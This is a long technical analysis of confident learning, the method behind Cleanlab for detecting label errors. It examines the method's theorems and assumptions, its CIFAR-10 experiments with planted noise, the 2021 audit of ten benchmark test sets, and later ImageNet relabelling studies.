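This result assumes there are no collisions, but it does not need the column condition. That matters when most of a class is mislabelled. Suppose 60% of the dogs are labelled fox and 10% of the foxes are labelled dog, with 600 dogs and 400 foxes as before. An ideal model gives each dog a probability of 0.40 for dog and 0.60 for fox, so the disagreement method counts every dog as a fox. The thresholds are 0.357 for dog and 0.75 for fox. Dogs reach only the dog threshold, and the confident joint is exactly right. However,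 the final step that Cleanlab adds would remove the flags from the mislabelled dogs, because fox is their most probable class.

The three-class example shows that excluding collisions is a real restriction. If the model multiplies every probability for class 1 by 1.5, the threshold for class 1 rises to 0.556. Members of class 2 still reach both thresholds, but they now score 0.60 for class 1 and 0.55 for class 2, so the method assigns them to the wrong class. This happens because the rule for collisions compares the raw scores, without the correction for overconfidence that the thresholds provide.

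### Errors in individual predictions

Theorem 2 allows a different error for every example and every class. Let e(j; x) be the difference between the predicted and the ideal probability of class j, and let e(j) be its average over all examples. The threshold for class j then moves from t(j) to t(j) + e(j). The theorem requires each error to differ from this average by less than the distance between the ideal probability and the threshold:

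|e(j; x) − e(j)| < |ideal p(j; x) − t(j)|.

If this holds, a prediction is above the shifted threshold exactly when the ideal probability is above the original one, so every example goes into the same cell as before. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the errors are uniformly distributed over the permitted range, although they note that any bounded symmetric distribution would work. They also keep the row condition, exclude collisions and let the number of examples go to infinity. The last assumption makes the average error among the examples labelled j equal the average over the whole dataset.

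The paper illustrates the theorem with a dog labelled fox, but the ideal probabilities it gives for that dog, 0.9 and 0.2, add up to more than 1. In the collection of dogs and foxes, where they do add up to 1, a dog has ideal probabilities of 0.85 for dog and 0.15 for fox, and the thresholds are 0.820 for dog and 0.797 for fox. If the errors average zero, the predicted probability for fox can be almost 0.65 too high before it reaches the fox threshold, but the one for dog can be only 0.03 too low before it falls below the dog threshold. A dog labelled fox with predictions of 0.80 for dog and 0.20 for fox reaches neither threshold, so the confident joint leaves it out, although its label looks highly suspect.

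The narrow margin is not an accident of these numbers. For a member of class i, the distance between the ideal probability and the class's own threshold is

Σ [p(given = i | true = i) − p(given = i | true = j)] × p(true = j | given = i), summed over j ≠ i.

The bracket is at most 1, so the distance can't exceed the share of wrong labels among the examples labelled i. If 1% of those labels are wrong, the permitted error is at most 0.01. If none are wrong, it is zero and the range shrinks to a single value, although Northcutt and colleagues state that this never happens. Theorem 2 therefore requires the most accurate predictions for classes with the smallest share of wrong labels.

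No real network is that accurate, and many correctly labelled examples fall below the average for their class, as A5 did in the worked example. The resulting error can still be small, because an example that meets no threshold is left out of the table rather than counted in the wrong cell, and rescaling may correct for the omission.

### What the theorems assume about the data

Theorem 2 comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it requires every prediction to be on the correct side of every threshold, and the method sorts examples by comparing predictions with thresholds. The theorem shows that the counting rule tolerates imprecise probabilities, but not that training on noisy labels will produce probabilities within the permitted range. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) starts one step earlier, with the assumption that a model can learn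 the distribution of labels from enough data. Its guarantee is weaker, since it concludes only that wrong labels have a high loss and correct labels a low one with high probability.

The ideal condition also requires the input to reveal the true class. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a dog or a fox. Even the best possible model would predict 0.45 for the label dog and 0.55 for fox, halfway between the ideal predictions for the two classes. Neither probability reaches the threshold for its class.

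Class-conditional noise is also essential. The careful annotator labels 88 of 100 Shibas as foxes, along with 2 of the other 500 dogs. Suppose her 20 mislabelled foxes are random. A model that learns her habits perfectly gives Shibas a probability of 0.88 for fox, other dogs 0.996 for dog, and foxes 0.95 for fox. The thresholds are 0.940 for dog and 0.933 for fox, so all 100 Shibas fall below both. The confident joint therefore contains only 22 errors, and the rescaled table gives an error rate of 2.3%, while the true rate is 11%. All 22 flags are correct, so precision is 100%, but recall is only 20%.

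### Planting errors in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cat and truck. Northcutt and colleagues treated the original labels as true. They generated noise transition matrices at random and used them to change 20%, 40% or 70% of the training labels. The chance of a wrong label depended only on the image's class, so the errors satisfied the assumption.

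The experiments also varied the *sparsity* of the errors, the share of off-diagonal cells in the joint distribution that are zero. Real errors tend to be sparse. At zero sparsity, images of any class can be mislabeled as any other class, while at a sparsity of 0.6 only 36 of the 90 possible confusions occur.

The researchers computed the out-of-sample probabilities using four-fold cross-validation with ResNet-50 networks, a standard design for image classification. They then removed the flagged images, trained new networks on the rest, and tested them on the unaltered test images. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random starting weights.

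### How many planted errors the method found

With 20% of the labels wrong and zero sparsity, the off-diagonal counts had a precision of 67% and a recall of 86%, which means the method found about 8,600 of the 10,000 errors. With 40% wrong, precision was 78% and recall was 91%, or about 18,200 of 20,000 errors.

Precision was higher at 40% noise because there were twice as many errors to find, even though the method wrongly flagged a larger share of the correct labels. It flagged about 5,100 of 30,000 correct labels (17%) at 40% noise, compared with about 4,200 of 40,000 (11%) at the lower noise level.

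These false alarms probably came from the cross-validation models, which must often have given a high probability to the wrong class for an image whose label was correct. A ResNet-50 trained on the labels with 20% errors classified only 78.4% of the test images correctly, and the cross-validation models were trained on three-quarters of those labels. Input-dependent noise can't be the cause, since the experiment had none.

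The other selection methods balanced precision and recall differently. Pruning by class found 96% of the errors at 20% noise, but only 64% of the labels it flagged were errors. At 40% noise, pruning by noise rate had the higher precision, 82%, and a recall of 88%. Greater sparsity made little difference at 20% noise, but at 40% it lowered the recall of the off-diagonal counts from 91% to 84%.

### How accurate the estimated joint distribution was

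At both noise levels, the estimated joint distribution had a root-mean-square error of about 0.004 per cell. Counting simple disagreements and rescaling the counts in the same way gave an error of 0.005 to 0.007. With 40% noise and a sparsity of 0.6, more than 80% of the cells were within 0.005 of their true values.

These errors look tiny partly because the table's 100 cells add up to 1, so the average cell is only 0.01. An estimate that assumed no wrong labels would have a root-mean-square error of at least 0.0067 at 20% noise and 0.013 at 40%. Confident learning was clearly better than that, particularly at 40%, but an error of 0.004 could still mean a considerable mistake in the total share of wrong labels.

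The results for pruning by class show how large that mistake was. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, give a simple identity for any set of flags:

share of labels flagged = true error rate × recall / precision.

Pruning by class removes as many labels as the estimated joint distribution implies are wrong, so the share it flags is the estimated error rate. At 20% noise and zero sparsity, that share is 0.20 × 0.96/0.64 = 30%. At 40% noise, it is 0.40 × 0.94/0.76, or about 49%. The method overestimated the error rate by roughly ten percentage points in both experiments, even though the noise satisfied its assumption.

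### Accuracy after cleaning, and the collapse at 70%

The next table compares networks trained on all the labels with networks trained after removal of the suspected errors. The figures are the percentage of test images classified correctly, except in the last column, which gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated joint distribution.

| Wrong labels | Sparsity | No cleaning | Disagreement | Off-diagonal counts | Error of the joint |
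|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 0.004 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 78.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 0.004 |
| 40% | 0 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 0.004 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 57.3 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 0.005 |
| 70% | 0 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 32.4 | 0.011 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 26.8 | 30.6 | 34.5 | 0.017 |

At 20% noise and zero sparsity, cleaning raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, even though a third of the removed labels were correct. Losing some good examples evidently hurt accuracy much less than training on thousands of wrong labels. Cleaning by disagreement alone raised accuracy by 11.2 points. The thresholds added 1.5 points at 20% noise and 2.8 at 40%. These gains are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most about 0.2 points for these two methods below 70% noise.

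Part of the gain may come from the final training. To match some rival methods, Northcutt and colleagues also trained with Co-Teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, and reported the better of the results with and without it. But Co-Teaching on the uncleaned labels reached only 81.2% at 20% noise and zero sparsity, so removing the flagged images probably accounts for most of the improvement.

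The method failed at 70% noise. Across the four levels of sparsity, none of the five ways of selecting labels produced a network with more than 42% accuracy, and the error of the estimated joint distribution was 0.010 to 0.017. Only three labels in ten were correct, so the checking models had very little to learn from. The matrices may also have violated the row and column conditions, because with so many wrong labels, unevenly spread, one wrong label can easily be more common in a class than the right one.

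### A stronger checking model

Li and colleagues repeated the test with a much better checking model, ViT-S, a small vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. They trained it further on CIFAR-10 labels with planted errors, ran the Cleanlab package on four-fold predictions, and evaluated the flags on 5,000 training images. Two experiments spread the errors evenly over all the wrong classes. A third changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as truck to automobile, and swapped labels between cat and dog. The estimated rate is the share of labels flagged, and recall follows from the identity above.

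| Planted errors | True error rate | Estimated rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 20.3% | 20.5% | 96% | 97% |
| Spread evenly | 58.4% | 54.9% | 97% | 91% |
| Moved to a similar class | 20.1% | 17.4% | 77% | 67% |

With evenly spread errors, the method performed almost as well as the theorems predict. Even when more than half the labels were wrong, removing the flagged images raised test accuracy from 48.1% to 94.0%. The earlier collapse at 70% therefore doesn't show a fixed limit between 40% and 70%. But the two studies planted errors differently, and evenly spread errors make the test easier because the correct label remains far more common than any single wrong one.

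Moving labels to similar classes hurt the method badly, although the overall error rate was the same as in the first row and the errors still depended only on the true class. The margins in Theorem 2 help explain this. If 40% of dogs are labeled cat and 40% of cats are labeled dog, an ideal model gives a dog 0.60 for dog and 0.40 for cat, and both thresholds are 0.52. An error of 0.08 in the dog probability or 0.12 in the cat probability is enough to cross a threshold. If instead 20% of each class's labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the ideal probabilities are 0.80 for the true class and about 0.02 for each of the others. The threshold is then 0.644, and the margins are 0.16 and 0.62. Similar classes are also harder for the model to tell apart, so its errors are likely to be larger where the margins are smaller.

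The number of classes matters too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 20% evenly spread errors gave a precision of only 76%. Moving labels to similar classes reduced precision to 56%, and the method estimated an error rate of 47.4% when the true rate was 39.9%.

### The rankings against rival methods

Northcutt and colleagues presented confident learning as better than seven recent methods for training on noisy labels. Those methods date from 2015 to 2019, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. At 20% noise and zero sparsity, the best of the seven, INCV, reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for confident learning's off-diagonal counts. At 40% noise, all seven were less accurate at a sparsity of 0.6 than at zero sparsity. Mixup, which trains on blends of images and labels, fell from 76.1% to 59.8%, while the off-diagonal counts stayed at about 87%.

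Newer detectors outperform confident learning in more recent comparisons. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) planted errors in CIFAR-10, used a nine-layer network, and let each method flag as many labels as there were errors. In *pair-flip* noise, every mislabeled image of a given class gets the same wrong label. The table gives the percentage of errors each method missed.

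| Method | Pair-flip, 20% | Spread evenly, 20% | Spread evenly, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 33.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Off-diagonal counts | 23.1 | 23.8 | 12.4 |
| Pruning by class | 33.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Pruning by noise rate | 23.8 | 15.0 | 10.9 |
| Probabilities averaged over training | 6.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 |

Of the four older methods, the off-diagonal counts missed the fewest errors under pair-flip noise and the most under evenly spread noise, so their ranking depends on the kind of noise planted. The last row shows a method that Pickler and colleagues propose, which averages a model's probabilities over every pass through the training data and compares the given label with the strongest alternative. The model judges the same examples it trains on, which confident learning avoids. The method still works because the average includes predictions from early in training, before the model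 has memorized the wrong labels. It needs one training run, while cross-validation needs several.

Confident learning normally determines how many labels to flag, so fixing that number could put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the number of flags given by the off-diagonal counts. The averaging method still missed fewer errors, 3.3% against 15.6% under pair-flip noise and 14.1% against 24.5% with 20% of errors spread evenly.

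Li and colleagues propose another alternative to confident learning, which looks at how each example would change the parameters of a trained model. It flags a label if giving the example another class's label makes that pattern of changes fit the other class better. When they changed CIFAR-10 labels to those of similar classes, 96% of the method's flags were correct, compared with 77% for confident learning. Their method needed only one trained model and no cross-validation.

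## Ten standard test sets and the errors found in them

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues looked for naturally occurring label errors, rather than planted ones, in ten of the most cited datasets of the previous twenty years. They used confident learning to decide which labels people should check. Six of the datasets contain images, three contain text and one contains sound clips. The researchers concentrated on test sets, where a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as a mistake and can change which of two models looks better.

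### From predictions to confirmed errors

For most of the datasets, the researchers trained a model on the training set and then trained it further on the test set by cross-validation. For ImageNet, they started with a publicly available ResNet-50 instead of training their own model, and they used the validation set because the test set's labels aren't public. QuickDraw, Amazon Reviews and Caltech-256 have no separate test set, so the researchers studied each dataset in full.

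The researchers used the estimated joint distribution to calculate the expected number of label errors. They then flagged that many examples, starting with those that had the lowest normalized margins across the whole dataset. They flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 images, or 10.9%.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked the flagged examples. Five workers independently looked at each one, alongside typical examples of the given class and of the class the model predicted. They could choose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose the given label. Workers took about five seconds per image, and all the checking cost $1,623.

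| Dataset | Content | Labels | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small images, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small images, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | images | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | images | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
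| QuickDraw | doodles | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | online posts | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

Workers checked every flagged label except in the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon, where they checked random samples of 2,500 and 1,000. The researchers used these samples to estimate the total number of errors. In QuickDraw, 1,870 of the 2,500 labels were wrong, which implies 5.1 million errors among the 6.8 million flagged labels.

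On average across the ten test sets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, and the error rate was 3.3%. Both averages weight the test sets equally, even though QuickDraw is 5,000 times larger than MNIST. The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody had yet checked the labels the method hadn't flagged.

Precision was lowest for four of the image sets. In CIFAR-10, where very few of the original labels are wrong, a fifth of the flagged labels were actually wrong, compared with two-thirds in the experiment with 20% planted errors. A model makes mistakes even on a clean dataset, and when so few labels are wrong, its mistakes outnumber the label errors. CIFAR-100 has many more wrong labels, but with 100 classes, the model also has more chances to confuse one class with another.

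### Four kinds of error

A "wrong" label means different things across the ten datasets. An IMDB label records whether the reviewer gave the film a low or a high score, and a 20 Newsgroups label records where somebody posted a message. If a reviewer complains throughout and still gives the film 8 out of 10, the label "positive" is an accurate record of the score, but the workers were judging whether a reader could have guessed that score from the review.

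Northcutt and colleagues divided the confirmed errors into four kinds. An error is *correctable* if a majority of the workers chose the model's label instead. It is *multi-label* if a majority chose both labels, and *neither* if a majority rejected both. The rest are *non-agreement* errors, where no answer had a majority. The counts for QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews come from the samples. The researchers did not categorize the AudioSet errors.

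| Dataset | Errors | Correctable | Multi-label | Neither | Non-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
| Caltech-256 | 458 | 221 | 115 | 23 | 99 |
| ImageNet | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| QuickDraw | 1,870 | 1,047 | 20 | 240 | 563 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82 | 22 | 12 | 5 | 43 |
| IMDB | 725 | 173 | – | – | 552 |
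| Amazon Reviews | 732 | 302 | – | – | 430 |

Multi-label images count as errors even though their given label is correct. One ImageNet image labeled "mantis" shows a mantis and a fence. Workers who saw both chose "both", which counts against the given label under the three-of-five rule.

Non-agreement is even weaker evidence of a label error. It accounts for three-quarters of the errors in IMDB, where workers evidently couldn't agree on whether a review was positive or negative. Counting only the correctable errors reduces the average error rate of these nine datasets from 3.5% to 1.7%. That definition is too strict, because a label is also wrong when the image shows neither class, but the drop shows how much the reported error rate depends on what counts as an error.

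### The expert review of ImageNet

To find out how many errors the method had missed, Northcutt and colleagues reviewed a second set of ImageNet images more carefully. They randomly drew one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes where the method had flagged any.

The reviewers were the three authors, with help from an experienced data labeller. They didn't know which images the method had flagged, and they looked up animals and objects they didn't recognize. At least two of them judged each image. They agreed on 77% of the images and discussed the others until they reached a decision. On average this took 67 seconds per image.

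They judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged labels to be wrong. A flagged label was therefore 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, which makes the flags a sensible place to start checking. But there were eight times as many unflagged images, so most of the errors were among them:

- errors among the flagged images: 0.414 × 5,440 ≈ 2,250
- errors among the unflagged images: 0.160 × 44,560 ≈ 7,130
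- total: about 9,380, or 18.8% of the validation set
- recall: 2,250 / 9,380 ≈ 24%.

Northcutt and colleagues get the figure "closer to 20%" by adding the missed errors, about 14% of all images, to the 6% that the workers had confirmed. They don't calculate the recall, but by their counts the method found only about one error in four.

The same counts give a separate recall for each kind of error.

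| Kind of error | Share of flagged images | Share of unflagged images | Estimated number | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable | 17.7% | 3.2% | 2,390 | 40% |
| Neither | 10.6% | 3.7% | 2,230 | 26% |
| Multi-label | 13.1% | 9.1% | 4,770 | 15% |
| All | 41.4% | 16.0% | 9,380 | 24% |

Half of the estimated errors are multi-label images. Confident learning is unlikely to find these. If an image shows a mantis and a fence but is labelled only "mantis", a model that gives "mantis" a high probability won't reveal the missing label. Without these errors, the error rate falls to about 9% and recall rises to 33%. The method still missed three out of five correctable errors, where the model's second suggestion was the right class.

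The 16.0% comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so the true share could easily be from about 14% to 18%. That puts the total error rate between 17% and 21% and the recall between 22% and 27%.

Drawing one image per class is also a problem, because it gives a class with 40 flagged images the same weight as a class with one. Workers had confirmed errors in 54% of all the flagged ImageNet labels but only 49% of those in the sample, so flagged labels seem more likely to be wrong in heavily flagged classes. Raising the experts' figure by the same proportion would increase the recall only to 26%.

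The experts also disagreed with the workers about how to correct wrong labels. On the same 934 images, the workers found 205 correctable errors and the experts found 165. The experts chose "neither" almost twice as often. For one image labelled tick, the workers accepted the model's suggestion of scorpion. The animal is a camel spider, so the correct answer was "neither". Someone with five seconds to choose between two names will often pick the more plausible one, which is the model's suggestion.

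### Where the method goes wrong

Northcutt and colleagues attribute the method's failures to inaccurate predicted probabilities, which fall below the threshold for an image's true class or above the threshold for a wrong one.

Most of the example false alarms, in which a correct label was flagged as an error, are unusual views. One photograph shows only part of an old sewing machine. Another, labelled airplane, shows a runway from inside the cockpit. Other examples include a badly drawn 5 and a drinking straw used as a pole in a miniature village. In each case, the model had been trained on few similar images.

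This account doesn't separate an odd camera angle from a case like the Shibas, where the model has accurately learnt an annotator's consistent mistakes.

Northcutt and colleagues also say the human checks confirmed that the noise is mainly systematic mislabelling rather than unclear images, such as those with a finger over the lens. The checks can't establish this, because workers saw only the examples for which a model most strongly preferred another class, and an unclear image seldom produces a strong preference.

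### Model rankings before and after correction

Wrong test labels matter most if they change which model ranks first. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 publicly available ImageNet models, all trained on the original training labels. They measured *original accuracy* against the given labels, and *corrected accuracy* after replacing the labels of correctable images and removing the other confirmed errors. The two measures gave almost the same ranking on the validation set as a whole, because the 1,428 correctable images are only 2.9% of the images left after the removals.

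On those 1,428 images alone, the ranking almost turned upside down. PyTorch and Keras are two software libraries that distribute trained models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Rank | Corrected accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
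| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

NASNet-large reproduced the wrong label three times as often as ResNet-18, a much smaller network, and gave the corrected label less often. VentureBeat's *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets* reported that larger models did worse once the researchers had corrected ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Larger models did worse on the correctable images, but not on the corrected test sets as a whole.

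To estimate when the reversal would matter, Northcutt and colleagues simulated noisier test sets by removing correctly labelled images. If a share N of the remaining images is correctable, a model's corrected accuracy is

N × (accuracy on the correctable images) + (1 − N) × (accuracy on the others).

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when images with correctable label errors make up 9% of the test set, six percentage points above their actual share. This threshold depends heavily on how the two models compare on the other images. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the correctable images, so it overtakes at 9% only if ResNet-50 leads by just 0.9 points on the rest. For the Keras version, that lead would have to be 1.5 points. If the PyTorch version led by five points, ResNet-18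 would overtake it at 37%, a level of noise few people would accept in a test set.

### Learned errors or a biased selection?

Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reversal. Large models may have enough capacity to learn the annotators' systematic mistakes from the training set, while small ones learn only the broader patterns. Or researchers may have chosen the designs of newer models partly for their accuracy on the original validation labels, which favours designs that reproduce the errors. They say their experiments can't separate these two causes, and add that some models may also be less robust to the change in label distribution after correction. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) accepts the first explanation, arguing that larger models' greater capacity lets them learn mislabelled examples better.

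Another possible explanation is how the images were selected. A ResNet-50 selected images for which it predicted a class other than the given label, and workers could change the label only to that predicted class. On the correctable images, the ResNet-50 would therefore score 0% against the original labels and 100% against the corrected ones, regardless of its accuracy on other images.

Suppose 100 images have wrong labels and the checking model predicts the true class for 60 of them. Only those 60 can become correctable, and in this example they all do. A better model predicts the true class for 70 of the 100, but only 50 of those are correctable, so it scores 83% on the correctable images. A weaker model that is similar to the checking model predicts the true class for only 55, but 54 of those are correctable, so it scores 90%. The weaker model scores higher because its predictions resemble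 those used to select the images.

Several results in the 2021 appendix fit this explanation better than the one about capacity. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and capacity, yet one ranks 2nd and the other 28th. PyTorch models fill the first twelve places, and of the seven designs that appear in both libraries, six had higher corrected accuracy in the PyTorch version. AlexNet and two versions of the very compact SqueezeNet fill three of the last four places, although their limited capacity should have protected them. Among the ResNets, corrected accuracy mostly fell with depth, from 82.4% with 18 layers to 70.5% with 152, but among the plain VGG networks it rose from 70.4% with 11 layers to 72.3% with 19.

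The selection effect doesn't explain everything either. The checking model's original and corrected accuracies would add up to 100%, but none of the 34 models' do, so none of them made exactly the predictions that selected the images. Further training on the validation images could account for the difference. But ResNet-18 comes closest to the expected pattern of 0% original and 100% corrected accuracy, and it isn't obvious why a ResNet-50 trained further on these images should resemble ResNet-18 more than the original ResNet-50.

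Careless workers probably didn't cause the reversal, because it also appeared on the 468 images for which all five workers chose the correction. But the same checking model had selected those images and proposed their new labels. The negative relation between original and corrected accuracy disappeared with top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the label is among the model's five most probable classes.

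Northcutt and colleagues found a similar reversal among 13 models on CIFAR-10, where the correctable set has just 18 images. VGG-11 gave the corrected label for 12 of them and the larger VGG-19 for 7, a difference of only five images.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had earlier described a related bias. An image entered ImageNet only if workers had often confirmed its label, so asking new workers the same question gives biased results.

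Model rankings are usually much more stable than accuracies, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, so the word "destabilize" in the study's title also needs qualifying. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* adds that when annotators are unreliable, one noisy label per example is the best choice for a benchmark.

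Random errors lower all models' scores in much the same way, so the ranking can stay the same. Errors that some models reproduce more than others are more likely to change it. For example, *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images that is not one of the ten datasets. After the relabelling, two versions of the model InternVL2.5 fell from near the top to the bottom of the ranking by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

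### A new set of labels for ImageNet

For a fairer test of whether models learn label errors, people must find the errors without a single model choosing which images they check. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by relabelling all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice immediately and that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. They worked on groups of related classes and consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified wildlife photographs. One photograph labelled horned viper showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

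In the new ReImageNet labels, 33.3% of the images have more than one correct label. Earlier reviews had put this share between 11.0% and 21.6%. The 2021 experts' counts imply less than 10%, but the experts could choose only between the given label and one alternative, so they would have missed any third object.

Volkov and colleagues count an original label as correct if its class appears anywhere in the image. By that standard, about 12% of the labels are wrong. These include the labels of 2,763 images with one correct label other than the original, 1,387 with several correct labels, none of them the original, and 1,886 that show none of the 1,000 classes. Removing multi-label images from the 2021 estimate leaves 9%, which is not far below 12%.

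Confident learning's own estimate was 10.9%, which now looks very accurate, though partly by luck. By the experts' counts, excluding multi-label images, about 3,900 of the flags were false alarms and the method missed about 3,100 errors, so the two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out.

Volkov and colleagues also tested ten models on the new labels. The table covers images with one correct label, grouped by whether the original label was right or wrong.

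| Type of model | Original label right | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four models trained on ImageNet labels | 93.8–96.9% | 35.6–36.7% |
| Three image–text models | 92.9–94.2% | 42.6–43.7% |
| Three multimodal language models | 77.2–80.9% | 45.7–46.1% |

The models trained on ImageNet labels are among the best on correctly labelled images and the worst on mislabelled ones, which supports the idea that models learn label errors from the training set. The results are much weaker evidence about the effect of model size. EVA-02, the most accurate of the four overall, scored only about one percentage point lower than EfficientNetV2 on the mislabelled images, while the gap between NASNet-large and ResNet-18 in the earlier study was 16 points. But all four are strong models, and none is comparable to ResNet-18.

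Selection may have influenced these results too. The annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, an image–text model, and, in a second round, from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have swayed the annotators. If so, the new labels favour the two types of model that did best on the mislabelled images.

Correcting the whole validation set also changed the ranking slightly. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth of the ten, behind two image–text models it had narrowly beaten on the original labels. In the 2021 comparison, the ranking stayed almost the same, but all 34 models had been trained on ImageNet labels, and corrections affect rankings more when models are trained on data from different sources.

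### What the 2026 audits add

Other researchers have begun to use these labels as a reference. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which studies how to audit labels with fewer checks, uses only the 30,908 images that have exactly one valid label both before and after correction. This avoids having to decide how to handle multi-label images.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 review in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. With uncertain cases set aside, 11.1% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agree on whether the label is right for only 86% of the images. The measured precision and recall of a detection method on ImageNet therefore depend on which review is used as ground truth.

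Guo mainly asked what happens when researchers build a harder test set by keeping the images that models get wrong. This collects label errors, because a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those have a wrong label. All 66 models in his main group misclassify the same 1,892 images, and 61% of those have a wrong label.

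One of Guo's rules selected images that four models all misclassified. These made up 10.8% of the validation set, almost the same as the share that confident learning flagged in 2021, and 41% of their labels were wrong. With multi-label images excluded, the expert review found that 28% of the labels flagged by confident learning were wrong. The comparison is rough because the reviewers and the sampling were different, but the 13-point gap suggests that agreement among several models is better evidence of a label error than one model's margin. Requiring all 66 models to misclassify an image raises the precision further but finds only about a fifth of the wrong labels.

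For CIFAR-10, Guo used a separate collection of about 50 human votes per image and counted a label as wrong if the most common vote was for another class. This gives an error rate of 0.8%, or about 80 labels. Northcutt and colleagues had estimated 0.54%, and their workers agreed on a different class for only 18 images.

The errors have also spread to newer benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that one image–text model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and half of its images come from ImageNet. Of the ImageNet images that Guo could match to the originals and that had a clear annotation, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. He rescored his models on these images, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in them. The ranking changed little, and the top ten models moved by at most two places. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3%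 to 65.3% because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. A quarter of the predictions that had counted as mistakes were now correct, but 13% of those that had counted as correct named a class that wasn't in the image.

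## Human annotators' errors on CIFAR images

Three datasets attach new human labels to CIFAR images. Researchers treat the original CIFAR labels as the true ones, so they know which of the new labels are wrong and don't have to estimate how many errors confident learning missed, as the reviewers of ImageNet did. Because people made these errors, they also show how annotators actually go wrong, which planted errors don't.

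### Three sets of human labels

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using workers on Mechanical Turk. CIFAR-10N has three annotations per image and CIFAR-100N has one. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, describe two ways of combining the three. The *aggregate* version takes the majority vote, and 9.0% of its labels are wrong. The *worst* version uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three is wrong, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. Building the worst version requires knowing the true labels, so it is a stress test that wouldn't arise from ordinary labeling. With a single annotation per image, 17.2% of CIFAR-10N labels are wrong. In CIFAR-100N, where annotators had to choose among 100 classes, 40.2% are wrong.

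CIFAR-10H, the dataset used in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), has about 51 annotations for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues chose one annotation per image at random, and 5.1% of these labels were wrong. That is less than a third of the error rate for single annotations in CIFAR-10N, although both datasets use the same classes. The error rate evidently depends on the annotators and labelling conditions as well as on the images.

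The 2021 study of test sets estimated that 5.85% of CIFAR-100's original test labels are wrong, so some of the supposed errors in CIFAR-100N are probably corrections.

### Evidence that the errors depend on the image

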